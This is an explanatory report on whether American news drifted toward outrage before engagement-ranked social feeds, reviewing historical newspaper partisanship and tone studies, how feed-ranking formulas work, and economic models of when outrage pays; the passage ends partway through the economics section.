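# Did news markets drift toward outrage before algorithms optimized for engagement?

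## What the question asks and how it could be answered

American news sellers have competed for readers since at least the 1830s, when one-cent daily papers first went on sale in the streets of New York. Social media platforms joined the competition in the 2000s, and around 2009 they started to rank what each user saw by predicted reactions, such as clicks, replies and shares. Many critics blame that ranking for the anger in public debate. Others answer that lurid newspapers and partisan cable channels came first, and suspect that the platforms only discovered a demand that editors had been meeting for a century. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because they use "outrage" in several senses and partly because "more outrage" can mean more than last year, more than a rival paper, or more than another feed.

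### Outrage and its neighbors

Outrage here means content that expresses or provokes moral anger at a person or group. Headlines about an imaginary warehouse fire show how it differs from sensationalism, negativity and partisanship. "Mayor who gutted fire inspections shrugs as families bury their dead" is an outrage headline because it accuses the mayor of wrongdoing. "Inferno! Night of terror on the waterfront" blames nobody, but it is sensationalism, which means choosing topics (crime, scandal, disaster) or a presentation to arouse attention and emotion, with or without anger. "Forty families homeless as winter nears" is only negative, since negativity covers any unfavorable tone, including sadness and fear. "Experts praise Democrats' fire-safety plan" is partisan, which means it favors one political party in the amount or tone of coverage, and such coverage can be cheerful.

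These four can move in different directions. A newspaper that drops its party allegiance and covers more murders instead becomes less partisan and more sensational. An epidemic makes the news more negative even if no reporter accuses anybody, so rising negativity is weak evidence of rising outrage. A shift from hard news (coverage of public affairs) to soft news (crime, celebrity, sport and human interest) might even reduce outrage, if most accusations appear in political coverage.

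Measurement makes this problem worse. *Bad News or Mad News?* applied four word lists to roughly 55,000 front-page stories, one for general negativity and three for fear and anger. Fear and anger were distinct measures. Negativity tracked anger more closely than fear, but this seemed to come from a small number of foreign-policy words in the anger lists, so the result doesn't clearly justify treating bad news as angry news. For example, a list that counted "attack" as an angry word would score a dry battlefield dispatch as angry. Any long historical series based on word counts has this problem to some degree.

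### How engagement-based ranking works

Engagement is recorded behavior such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. Engagement-based ranking orders posts for each user by a weighted sum of predicted engagement. *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (Mosseri, 2018), a short explainer from Facebook, divides ranking into an inventory of stories, signals about them, predictions, and a relevancy score. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023), from the Knight First Amendment Institute, and the documentation that X, formerly Twitter, published with its code (X, 2026) give fuller descriptions that closely match Facebook's.

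1. The platform collects candidate posts. X takes some from accounts the user follows and finds others by searching all posts for ones that resemble the user's past interests. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. Scoring every post in existence would take far too long, so platforms first cut the pool to a few hundred.
2. A statistical model estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this user will take each of several actions. In effect it asks how similar users reacted to similar posts. The inputs are mostly traces of behavior: Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists the seconds a user spent on status updates in the past 14 days, and the number of comments on the post. X predicts fifteen actions, from liking a post to blocking its author.
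3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the candidates by score, with some adjustments (X lowers the scores of authors who already appear in the feed), and shows the top of the list.

With three actions, the sum in step 3 is

score = w(click) × P(click) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(share) × P(share)

where each P is a predicted probability and each w a weight. Take two invented posts. Post A links to "Council approves bond for new water mains", and Post B to the headline about the shrugging mayor.

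| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Share | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Score | | | 0.22 | | 0.48 |

The post about the mayor (B) ranks first, although the user is more likely to click on the one about the water mains (A). (Real probabilities are lower. According to Narayanan, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts.) If all three weights are 1, Post A scores 0.135 and Post B scores 0.13, so the order flips. It also flips if the formula keeps the original weights but subtracts 20 times the probability that the user will tap "not interested" (0.001 for A and 0.02 for B). The scores are then 0.20 for A and 0.08 for B.

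The table has no row for anger. Post B rises because people reply to it, and the same weights would push wedding photographs up if they drew more replies than accusations do. Whether engagement ranking raises outrage therefore depends on people's behavior as well as the weights in the formula.

Companies also choose the weights and keep revising them, so a finding about "the algorithm" applies only to the weights in use during the period studied. When Twitter released its formula in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like as much as half a retweet, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* that Twitter stored the weights apart from the code because it adjusted them so often. Facebook weighted a reshare at 30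 times a like in 2018 and cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020. By one user's reading of X's public code (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*), the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 by December.

### From party papers to ranked feeds

| From | Who or what selects the news | What the seller can count |
|---|---|---|
| 1790s | Party press: editors with party backing | Subscribers, and printing contracts from allies in office |
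| 1833 | Penny press: cheap dailies that live on street sales and advertising, beginning with the New York *Sun* | Copies sold |
| Mid-1890s | Yellow press: the sensational New York papers of Joseph Pulitzer and William Randolph Hearst | Copies sold |
| 1950s | Three-network television: ABC, CBS and NBC | Audience ratings |
| 1980 | Cable news: CNN, then Fox News and MSNBC in 1996 | Ratings, and fees from cable operators |
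| 2009 | Ranked feeds | Each user's clicks, replies, shares and viewing time |

Audience measurement predates the last row of the table. Advertisers paid for audiences, so a paper's income depended largely on its circulation. An editor who led with a murder because yesterday's murder had sold well was already optimizing for circulation. In 1914, advertisers and publishers set up the Audit Bureau of Circulations to check the figures, which publishers tended to inflate. Nielsen began rating national television programs in 1950.

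Measures of audience response became more detailed. Circulation measures the sales of a whole edition, so an editor could only guess which story had sold it. Ratings measure the audience for a program or part of one. A ranking system gets feedback on every post from every user and builds a separate front page for each of them. When Facebook announced a redesign in 2011, the company itself promised that the feed would act "more like your own personal newspaper" (Tonkelowitz, 2011, *Interesting News, Any Time You Visit*).

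The year each platform adopted engagement ranking is less clear than the table suggests. Facebook's News Feed began in 2006 as an algorithmic selection of friends' activity and had become a real-time stream by 2009, according to Adweek's *Facebook's Latest News Feed Redesign*. A HuffPost timeline dates the chronological version to March 2009 and the return of an algorithmic default to October. The October change is the first that clearly fits the definition used here. Boulton (2009), in *Facebook Offers Real-Time, Highlight Reel News Feed for the Homepage*, quotes a Facebook engineer explaining that the feed picked stories by how many friends had liked and commented on them and "how likely you are to interact with that story". A separate Live Feed showed everything as it happened. Tonkelowitz's 2011 post describes News Feed until then as chronological, which is hard to reconcile with the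 2009 announcement. The safest reading is that Facebook introduced ranking by likely interaction in 2009 and combined top and recent stories into a single stream in 2011. However, Facebook's 2010 formula, EdgeRank, used weights that engineers set by hand for each type of item, favoring photos over text, for example. Machine-learned predictions replaced it later.

YouTube never had a chronological era in the same sense. By its own later account, in 2008 it ranked videos by popularity on one page for everybody, then personalized its suggestions and rewarded clicks until 2012. In September of that year, *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (YouTube, 2012) announced a switch to time spent viewing and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example of what clicks had encouraged, which is sensationalism but has nothing to do with outrage. Views immediately fell by 20%. The 2012 change therefore replaced one engagement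 measure with another.

Twitter's switch to a ranked timeline has the clearest date. The company introduced a ranked selection of "best" tweets as an option in February 2016 (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Twitter's New Algorithmic Filtering Is Here and Optional*) and made the ranked timeline the default for everyone in mid-March (Morris, 2016, *Twitter's Feed is No Longer Live*).

Newspaper and television coverage before 2009 appeared without ranked social feeds, while the years from 2009 to 2016 are a mixture. Finding plenty of outrage before 2009 would show that news markets can produce it without ranking, but not how much ranking adds.

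### Three sources of outrage

Imagine that somebody's daily news contains a great deal of outrage. The audience may have chosen it: put a calm and an angry version of one story side by side and this person takes the angry one. (People may also say, when asked, that they would rather have the calm one.)

Competition among sellers may have pushed news toward outrage before algorithms did. A newspaper with no local rival can bore its readers a little and keep them. An outlet with rivals has to consider the marginal reader or viewer, the person whom a small change in content would win or lose. If outrage attracts that person, the people who would have read or watched anyway get more of it too.

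Alternatively, a ranking objective may have selected the outrage. In this case, the posts already exist, the user's tastes and followed accounts don't change, and only the order of the posts determines which ones the user sees before they stop scrolling. The effect can be large because people see only part of what is available. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it ranked its feed, users missed 70% of the posts in it.

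Each account needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers can test audience choice by varying a headline's wording and recording who clicks. They can study competition by comparing markets with more and fewer sellers, but such markets differ in many other ways, and researchers can't assign newspapers to towns at random. Economists therefore look for an instrument, a source of near-random variation in exposure such as a cable channel's position in the local line-up, to separate cause from correlation. Ranking is in principle the easiest of the three to study by experiment, because a platform can show different users different feeds on the same day.

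The three also influence one another. Ranking models adjust to what audiences choose, and publishers learn from what the models promote. Narayanan therefore objects to choosing between explanations such as "people on Twitter are too negative" and "the Twitter algorithm rewards negativity", and regards most such patterns as products of both. If he is right, there may be no way to divide the blame into percentages, even with perfect data.

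### More than what?

A claim that something increased outrage needs a comparison. Historical claims need an earlier decade scored on the same scale. Claims about competition need similar towns with fewer newspapers, and claims about audience choice need a neutral version of the same story. For ranked feeds, researchers measure amplification, which is the difference in exposure to some kind of content between a ranked feed and a stated comparison feed. Choosing a different comparison feed changes the amplification even if the ranked feed stays the same.

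The usual comparison is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. This feed has biases of its own, so it isn't a neutral baseline. If a user follows 95 accounts that post once a day and five that post 40 times a day, the five produce 200 of the day's 295 posts. If those five post angrily about politics, about two-thirds of the feed will be angry political posts. Although the user chose to follow those five, they had little say in the proportions. Other people's reposts also add posts from accounts the user never chose to follow. Narayanan notes that "reverse chronological" is itself an algorithm, and that it can favor accounts that already have a large reach.

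Researchers have used different comparisons. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared a reverse-chronological control feed with two others, one ranked by engagement and one that pushed down "super-posters". The latter directly addresses the problem of the five loud accounts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* also considers a feed ordered by what users say they want. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* reports on a comparison of the "Following" and "For You" feeds of 715 X users. That comparison is natural because both feeds are in the same account, but "For You" both ranks by engagement and adds posts from accounts the user does not follow. Either or both of these could explain a difference between the feeds.

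The comparison also depends on whether outrage is measured as a share of the feed or as the total a person sees. If outrage makes up 12 of every 100 posts in a ranked feed and 8 of every 100 in a chronological one, its share is 1.5 times as high in the ranked feed. But people also see less of a chronological feed. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) cites a group of users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed long term and who received about 38% fewer impressions per day as of November 2021. It also cites Meta experiments in 2020 in which semi-chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. At Twitter's rate, someone who would have seen 100 ranked posts sees 62 chronological ones, about five of them outraged, so the ratio of totals is 2.4. This ratio is higher because the amount of outrage a person sees depends on how long they stay as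 well as on what the feed contains.

Comparing users on the same platform has another limit, whichever feed is the baseline. People on the chronological feed still read posts by authors whose audience mostly sees ranked feeds. If those authors have learned from ranking to write angrily, both groups see the angrier posts, and the difference between the groups will not measure that effect.

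## Charged language in American newspapers since 1850

Nobody has scored American newspapers for outrage on a single scale from 1850 to today. Researchers have instead built partial series that count party labels, count accusing words, or estimate the tone of a page or headline. These series measure different things, so they don't all move in the same direction.

The oldest series begin when most American newspapers were tied to a political party. *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980* (Hirano and Snyder 2024) quotes an estimate from the historian Michael McGerr that 95% of daily and weekly papers claimed loyalty to a party in 1850. For example, Thurlow Weed, a party boss who ran the Albany *Evening Journal*, used the paper to back William Seward for governor of New York in 1838. Politicians rewarded party loyalty with printing contracts and jobs such as postmaster.

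### From "slander" to straight news

*The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) tracks the party labels of daily papers in 152 large cities. In 1870, 11% of the dailies that covered politics described themselves as independent. By 1920, 62% did, and they had 73% of the circulation. The 62% includes papers that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic"; without them, the share is 40%. Until 1910, most of the growth came from new papers that started out independent. After that, existing party papers, especially Republican ones, became independent.

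A paper could call itself independent and still favor one side, so Gentzkow and colleagues also counted words. They searched digitized newspapers for "slander" and its variants, which editors used to dismiss charges against their own side, and divided the count by that of a neutral word, "January", to adjust for the total amount of text. "Slander" appeared about one-twelfth as often as "January" in the 1850s and about one-thirtieth as often by the 1920s, a fall of 60%. "Honest", a favorite word for defending party heroes, fell by about half between the late nineteenth century and the 1920s.

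This series is shaky. It rests on ten to fifty newspapers a year, nearly all from small towns, and the mix changes over time. The search engine counted pages rather than uses, so a page with one "slander" counted the same as a page with twelve. A word can also go out of fashion while people keep making the same accusation in other words. "Slander" is a legal term too, so it turns up in routine reports of lawsuits. If later papers carried more advertisements for January sales, the ratio would fall even if political writing hadn't changed.

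Gentzkow and colleagues partly address the last worry by dividing by the number of words that begin with "politic" instead, and they find a similar trend. They also checked "honest" in books, where it declined until 1885 and then leveled off. In newspapers the steep fall came after 1890, so a general change in English is probably not the whole explanation. But "slander" is a poor measure of outrage, because it mostly reflects one side's anger at the other side's accusations.

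Their comparison of two scandals is more convincing because it uses whole articles from known newspapers. Crédit Mobilier was the construction company of the Union Pacific Railroad. Oakes Ames, a congressman with a stake in it, sold shares to other politicians for roughly the value of one year's dividends. In September 1872, during President Grant's reelection campaign, the New York *Sun* published a letter that named these politicians. All but one were Republicans who supported Grant. Teapot Dome began in April 1922, with reports that the government had leased naval oil reserves to private companies. In January 1924, an oil executive revealed that he had lent $100,000 without security to the interior secretary, who had approved the leases.

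For each scandal, Gentzkow and colleagues collected the articles that 17 newspapers printed when the story broke and again when it came to a head. In the first two paragraphs of every article they counted "lie" and its synonyms, which they expected from papers on the defensive, and the editorial "we", which they expected from papers on the attack. These are the averages for September 1872:

| Papers | "Lie" and synonyms per article | Editorial "we" per article |
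|---|---|---|
| Republican, pro-Grant | 1.59 | 0.42 |
| Democratic or anti-Grant | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Independent | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The pro-Grant Albany *Evening Journal* wrote that the libel "was invented by knaves but it is retailed by fools". The *Sun* ran subheadlines including "The King of Frauds" and "Congressmen Who Have Robbed the People". Both plainly express outrage. Newspaper directories listed the *Sun* as independent, so leaving a party did not necessarily make a newspaper calmer.

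Fifty years later this language had almost vanished. The Teapot Dome articles used "lie" and "we" so rarely that Gentzkow and colleagues could not score the newspapers on those words. The articles stayed dry even in January 1924, an election year, when they covered a suspicious loan to a cabinet member. The duller subject, an oil lease rather than bribery charges during a presidential campaign, is therefore probably not the only reason for the change.

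Partisan newspapers' habit of omitting damaging news outlasted their use of charged language. In 1872, four of the eight pro-Grant papers alluded to the letter but never reported that it existed, and the other four reported it about two weeks late. In 1922, three Republican papers printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks. Both scandals embarrassed Republican administrations, so it is impossible to tell from them whether Democratic papers would have behaved the same way.

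Gentzkow and colleagues attribute the change to larger markets, cheaper printing and more competition. The share of big cities with three or more dailies rose from 31% in 1870 to 65% in 1890. If they are right, competition does not always push newspapers toward anger.

### A century of partisan coverage

Newspapers' self-declared party labels become nearly useless for measuring partisanship in the twentieth century, because by the 1930s more than half of newspapers called themselves some kind of independent. Hirano and Snyder therefore measured partisanship from 1880 to 1980 by how much space a newspaper gave to each party.

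They searched an online archive for phrases about each party's committees, rallies, conventions and primaries. They added phrases that cheer for a side ("Republican landslide") and phrases that insult one ("Democratic machine"). For each newspaper and each kind of phrase, they then calculated

Republican share = Republican pages / (Republican pages + Democratic pages)

and averaged the results. The insults count in reverse, so a page about a "Democratic boss" counts as a Republican page. Suppose a Republican paper has 60 Republican pages and 30 Democratic ones, which gives a share of 0.67. If a Democratic paper in the same state has 40 and 60, its share is 0.40, and the partisan gap between the two is 0.27. Comparing papers within a state matters because a Republican convention is bigger news in a state that Republicans usually win.

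The real gap was very close to this invented one. In the sample of 1,985 newspapers from 1880 to 1900, it averaged 0.26 within states and the same within cities. The gap was wider for insults than for neutral coverage, at 0.50 for "boss" and "machine" and 0.14 for committees.

The long-run figures come from 414 newspapers with at least fifty years of data. The gap fell from 0.26 in the late 1880s to 0.15 in the late 1910s and to zero in the late 1970s. More than half of the decline came after 1920, where Gentzkow and colleagues stop. Comparing the papers within fixed fifty-year windows gives a similar pattern, so individual papers changed their behavior and the decline isn't just due to partisan papers closing. The figures provide little evidence about the South, though, because Tennessee was the only southern state with a long-lived Republican paper.

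Differences in tone disappeared sooner. In 1890 Republicans proposed an "election bill" that Democrats called the "force bill", and the gap between the two sides' papers in which name they used was 0.31. In 1937, when the choice was between "court reform" and "court packing", the gap was 0.20. By 1949, when opponents of President Truman's health plan called it "socialized medicine", it was 0.01. Phrases such as "corrupt Republican" or "Democratic ring" lost most of their partisan pattern by the 1930s. By 1980 all but those containing "scandal" had almost gone out of use, which suggests that such accusations became rarer as well as more evenly spread. However, "boss" and "machine" stayed about as common.

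Hirano and Snyder found that the gap did not change significantly from 1980 to 2018, a period that includes the growth of talk radio, cable news and ranked feeds. Their sample shrinks after 1980, to nearly 200 papers in the 2010s, but it is still large enough to rule out a return to a gap close to that of the 1880s.

The long decline in partisanship is hard to explain. Larger counties had less partisan papers, as one would expect if advertisers wanted to reach everyone, but population growth accounts for little of the change over time. So do the local balance between the parties, the volatility of the vote and the total amount of political coverage. Together, the four factors account for a noticeable part of the convergence but leave most of it unexplained. Competition from less partisan radio and television doesn't explain the decline either. Radio ownership in the median county rose from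 25% to 75% of households in the 1930s, and television ownership from 1% to 82% in the 1950s, yet newspapers in counties that adopted either one faster did not become less partisan faster. These measures are rough proxies, and Hirano and Snyder warn that measurement error could hide real effects. They also mention explanations they couldn't test well, such as professional norms of objectivity and the growing use of wire-service copy.

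### The penny press and the yellow press

Less partisan newspapers could still be sensational. Most of the penny papers of the 1830s claimed political independence, according to the historian Michael Schudson, whom Hirano and Snyder cite. These papers also made crime a daily staple. The New York *Sun*, which sold for one cent when established papers cost six, ran short, often comic reports from the police court. In August 1835 it published a series claiming that the astronomer John Herschel had discovered winged people on the moon. The following year the New York *Herald* covered the murder of Helen Jewett, a prostitute, at great length, and its editor described visiting the room where she died.

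Most of this was sensationalism without much outrage. Police-court items were written to amuse readers, and the moon series gave them nobody to be angry at. The Jewett case was different because newspapers took sides over the young clerk accused of killing her and later acquitted by a jury.

Outrage was more prominent in the yellow press. Joseph Pulitzer bought the New York *World* in 1883 and mixed crime and scandal with crusades against corrupt officials, monopolies and slum landlords. Some of these attacks were justified. William Randolph Hearst bought the *Journal* in 1895, sold it for a cent a copy and hired away much of the *World*'s Sunday staff. Pulitzer cut his price from two cents to one. The two papers then competed with larger headlines, more pictures and indignant coverage of Spain's war against rebels in Cuba, calling the Spanish commander "the Butcher". When the American battleship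 *Maine* blew up in Havana harbor in February 1898, the *Journal* blamed an enemy on its front page within two days, without good evidence. It was soon claiming sales of more than a million copies a day.

The rivalry clearly shaped both papers, but it is a poor test of what competition does in general, because there is no comparable case in which Pulitzer had New York's popular market to himself, and because Hearst could run at a loss for years on a family mining fortune. A more restrained paper also succeeded in the same market. Adolph Ochs bought the failing *New York Times* in 1896 and advertised it as the decent alternative. In 1898 he cut its price from three cents to one, and circulation roughly tripled within a year. It seems that when two papers competed in the same style, a third could do well by avoiding it.

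The yellow style spread to other large cities, though most papers never adopted it. Delos Wilcox sorted big-city dailies by their contents around 1900 and classed about a third as yellow. Pulitzer toned down the *World* after the war with Spain. Hearst's papers faced boycotts in 1901, after an assassin shot President McKinley and critics remembered a *Journal* editorial that had seemed to condone political killing. Big headlines and illustrations meanwhile became normal everywhere. The New York tabloids brought back crime and scandal in the 1920s with their coverage of murder trials, in the same decade as the dry political reporting on Teapot Dome.

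Some of the best-known stories about this period are probably false. Hearst is supposed to have cabled the artist Frederic Remington in Cuba, "You furnish the pictures, and I'll furnish the war." The historian W. Joseph Campbell, in *Yellow Journalism* (2001), points out that the story comes from a single memoir, whose author was in Europe at the time, and that the telegram has never turned up. The message also makes little sense, because the rebellion Remington had gone to draw was already under way. Campbell also rejects the larger claim that the yellow papers caused the Spanish-American War. He found hardly any sign that McKinley's officials took the papers seriously, and thinks a diplomatic deadlock over Cuba explains the war better. His objections concern the papers' influence on the government, not what they printed, which included plenty of front-page outrage.

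### Negative tone since the 1970s

Only one long comparison measures outrage directly. Tufts Now's *Left is Mean but Right is Meaner* (2011) reports on work by Sarah Sobieraj and Jeffrey Berry, who studied ten widely syndicated newspaper columnists for ten weeks each in 1955 and 1975. They chose those dates to see whether the civil rights movement, the Vietnam War protests and Watergate had made columnists angrier. Outrage was virtually absent in both years. In 2009, columns averaged nearly six instances of outrage each.

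This is a large change, but the evidence for it is thin. Ten columnists are a small sample, opinion columns are a small part of a newspaper, and Sobieraj and Berry's definition of outrage is broader than the one used here because it includes mockery and exaggeration. The comparison also does not show when the rise occurred between 1975 and 2009. However, Facebook started to rank posts by likely interaction in 2009, so such ranking is very unlikely to have produced that year's columns.

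Books also turned toward emotional language during the same interval. In *The rise and fall of rationality in language*, Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues (2021) found that emotional words in Google Books became steadily rarer after 1850, but that the trend reversed in the 1980s and the reversal sped up around 2007. "Angry" is one of the words that follow this curve most closely (Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues, 2022, *Reply to Sun*). The mix of titles in Google's collection changes over time, which may distort the trend. But if the pattern is real, the turn toward emotional language went well beyond journalism, and an explanation that involves only news sellers would be too narrow.

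In *(Almost) 200 Years of News-Based Economic Sentiment*, van Binsbergen, Bryzgalova and colleagues (2024) analyzed the biggest newspaper collection, roughly 200 million pages from 13,000 local papers. They used a neural network that represents each word by the contexts in which it appears, so that words with similar uses get similar representations. They picked positive seed words such as "boom" and "profit" and negative ones such as "recession" and "layoff", gave related words a score between the two, and rated each page by its closeness to the scored words.

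According to the abstract of *(Almost) 200 Years of News-Based Economic Sentiment*, coverage became more negative in all states over the past half-century. The paper is about economic news, but its separate charts show the decline in general, non-economic tone, which falls from about 1980. After van Binsbergen and colleagues removed from economic tone whatever it shared with general tone, the remaining economic tone dropped around crises but had no long-run trend. They treated the growing negativity as a nuisance and adjusted their model for it, as London Business School's *Paper sheds light on historic economic sentiment* notes.

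The cause of the decline is still an open question. *(Almost) 200 Years of News-Based Economic Sentiment*, as excerpted on beSpacific, observes that a press which warns the public about risks will always lean negative. This could explain why average sentiment is low but not why it keeps falling. Van Binsbergen and colleagues discuss competition among newspapers as one possible reason. Local papers also lost readers, advertisers and staff during these decades, and a thinner paper may keep the crime report and drop the school concert. The overall tone would then become more negative even if no article became angrier.

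### Anger in headlines, 2000 to 2019

*Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* (Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt, 2022) comes closest to measuring anger in the news itself. The study used a language model to classify 23 million headlines from 47 popular American outlets as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or no emotion. Between 2000 and 2019, the share of headlines classified as anger rose by 104%, fear by 150%, sadness by 54% and disgust by 29%, while the share with no emotion fell by 30%. Anger increased in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and was higher to begin with in right-leaning ones.

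Rozado and colleagues chose outlets that were popular in 2019, some of which, such as Breitbart, did not exist in 2000. To check that the newer outlets weren't responsible for the trend, they repeated the analysis with the 18 outlets that have data for every year and got very similar results.

On a test set of 5,353 headlines, the model's emotion labels matched those of human raters only 39% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Human raters agreed with one another even less often, 36% of the time, so the disagreement is largely due to the task itself, since a ten-word headline often doesn't have one obvious emotion.

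Random errors of this kind would make a rise look smaller. If the model correctly labels 40% of angry headlines and wrongly labels 10% of all others as angry, a doubling of the true share from 10% to 20% would raise the measured share by only 23%, from 13% to 16%. So constant errors can't have produced the measured doubling, though errors that changed over time could have. Rozado and colleagues ran a simulation in which large samples recovered the true trend for every emotion except surprise, but they used the same error rates throughout.

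Some of the apparent rise in emotion may come from a change in the form of headlines, because a full sentence gives a model (or a person) more to read emotion into than a noun phrase does. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) examined about 40 million English-language headlines from several countries. In 2000, about half of *New York Times* headlines were noun phrases, such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers". Full sentences with verbs and pronouns gradually replaced them, and headlines grew by roughly a quarter of a word each year. The study found that negative tone doesn't depend on a headline's length, which weakens this explanation, but it did not test anger.

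Their results do support a broad increase in negativity, in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Times of India* and ABC News in Australia, and in a much larger collection that starts in 2010. Within the *New York Times*, negativity rose across sections such as world news and sports, so a shift from cheerful sections to grim ones can't be the cause. The rise differed little between outlets with high and lower ratings for journalistic quality, but it was stronger in right-leaning outlets. The titles of scientific papers became more positive over the same period, which suggests that the change is specific to news and not part of a general change in English.

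### After 2019

No long-term measure of anger seems to extend past 2019. Nickl and colleagues' headline data run a little later, but they measure negativity rather than anger. The most current series is the San Francisco Fed's *Daily News Sentiment Index*, which scores economic articles in 24 major newspapers from 1980 to August 2026.

In *Is the economic news becoming more negative*, Harris and Sojourner (2024) used this index to separate bad news from gloomy reporting. They modeled how its tone had historically followed growth, inflation, unemployment and share prices. The model fit well from 1988 to 2016. From 2018 the news was more negative than the model predicted, and the gap widened in 2021. Inflation two percentage points higher, or growth three points lower, would have accounted for the average gap. The gap then closed, and in the second half of 2023 the news was slightly more positive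 than predicted.

The gap opened and closed within six years, so it doesn't look like the result of a permanent incentive. It may reflect the pandemic, the politics of the period, or a model that handled sudden inflation badly. The finding also concerns economic news, so it provides little evidence about anger at people.

### Turning points and the arrival of ranked feeds

Facebook began ranking by likely interaction in 2009, and Twitter made its ranked timeline the default in 2016.

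| Series | What it measures | When it turned upward |
|---|---|---|
| Hirano and Snyder | Gap between the parties' newspapers | Did not, through 2018 |
| Tufts Now | Outrage in syndicated columns | Between 1975 and 2009 |
| van Binsbergen and colleagues | Negative tone in local papers | About 1980 |
| Scheffer and colleagues | Emotional words in books | 1980s, faster from about 2007 |
| Rozado and colleagues | Angry headlines | By 2008, with a break around 2010 |
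| Harris and Sojourner | Economic news gloomier than the economy | 2018, until mid-2023 |

The tone of local papers and the use of emotional words in books changed direction well before ranked feeds existed. The rise in the columns can't be dated precisely enough to place it before or after those feeds, and economic news became gloomier than the economy only in 2018, when they were already well established. Headline anger is the interesting case because its trend shifted so soon after Facebook's change. Rozado and colleagues speculate that platforms, and through them publishers, learned which headlines spread from the like and retweet buttons introduced in 2009.

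The timing is suggestive but weak evidence. With only twenty annual observations, it is hard to tell a break in 2009 from one in 2010. The statistical test is used to check whether the trend differs before and after a chosen year, so a significant result for 2010 doesn't show that 2010 fits better than 2008. Rozado and colleagues date the substantial rise in anger to "at least" 2008. Fear rose more than anger, yet they don't list it among the emotions with a significant break in 2010. Much else happened at about that time, including a financial crisis and the start of routine headline testing by publishers.

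A change in politicians' language could also explain the angrier headlines of the later years. The study *United States politicians' tone became more negative with 2016 primary campaigns* dates that change to June 2015. Because reporters quote politicians, headlines would have become angrier after that date even if editors had kept the same standards.

### How partisanship can stay flat while anger rises

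Hirano and Snyder's flat line after 1980 is compatible with Rozado and colleagues' doubling of anger, mainly because the flat line tracks a partisan gap, which is the difference between two groups of newspapers, not the total amount of accusation. If every newspaper in a state prints 50 pages a year about "Republican bosses" and 50 about "Democratic bosses", the gap is zero. If every newspaper prints 500 of each the next year, there is ten times as much accusation and the gap is still zero. Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets did become angrier together. Much anger in the news is also directed at targets that belong to no party, such as companies, celebrities, criminals and foreign governments.

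The studies also sample different outlets. Hirano and Snyder's sample consists of long-lived papers, many of them local, that sell to Republicans and Democrats in the same town. Rozado and colleagues' 47 outlets compete for a national audience online, where an outlet that appeals strongly to a minority can still reach millions of readers. A person could read more partisan and angrier news in 2018 than in 1990 by switching from a local paper to a national website, even if neither outlet had changed.

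Finally, the measures cover different parts of the newspaper. Hirano and Snyder counted whole pages, which are mostly routine reports. Rozado and colleagues scored headlines, which have to attract readers on their own once articles circulate separately from the edition. Headlines can become angrier while the articles under them keep the same tone. Sobieraj and Berry looked at columns, which people may read for the writer's anger.

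### Does "drift" describe the record?

Political coverage drifted away from outrage between the 1870s and the 1970s. Accusations of lying, hostile names for the other party's bills and phrases like "corrupt Republican" all declined, and for at least the first half of that time the newspaper business was growing and commercially competitive. Sensationalism followed no steady trend. It surged in the 1830s, the 1890s and the 1920s, in particular papers and mostly in big cities, and between surges it receded or other papers adopted its milder practices.

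"Drift" describes the increase in negative tone since about 1980 fairly well. It was gradual, appeared in every state, and started about three decades before ranked feeds.

Outrage itself is harder to judge. The columns suggest that it rose before 2009 and the headlines suggest that it rose further afterward, but the columns cover only a few points in time and the headline labels are noisy. Most likely, outrage declined for a long time, began to recover before algorithmic ranking, and may have risen faster during ranking's first decade. On this reading, the penny and yellow papers are evidence that a news market can produce outrage without an algorithm, but not that it does so steadily. This leaves open the conditions under which a seller gains from outrage.

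## Economic models of when outrage pays

An outrage story pays if it brings in more readers, or more of their time, than any other story the seller could have run. Whether competition makes that more likely depends mostly on what the marginal reader wants and whether the seller cares about anything besides money. Economists' models differ on both points, so their predictions about competition differ too. The models below deal with bias, quality or "harmful content". None has a variable for outrage, so each needs an extra assumption before it implies anything about anger.

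### Readers who buy for the news

Gentzkow and colleagues explain the decline of the party press with a model adapted from the economists Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat. A newspaper owner has a story that would hurt the owner's party and must decide whether to print it. Some readers buy the paper regardless. Another group, of size C, buys it only if it contains real news. Each reader brings in advertising revenue a, and each copy costs c to print. Printing the story also has a political payoff rθ, where θ is how much the story helps the owner's side (negative if it hurts) and r is how much the owner cares, or how well politicians reward loyalty. The owner prints if

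C(a − c) + rθ > 0

Suppose the story would attract 5,000 extra readers at a profit of one cent each, or $50, and the owner would give up $80 to suppress it. The story doesn't run. If the city grows and the extra readers number 10,000, the story earns $100 and runs. Cheaper paper has the same effect because it raises the profit per copy. Both changes happened. Newspaper subscriptions in the United States rose from 2.6 million in 1870 to 33 million in 1920, and by 1910 newsprint cost about a fifth of its 1870 price after adjusting for inflation.

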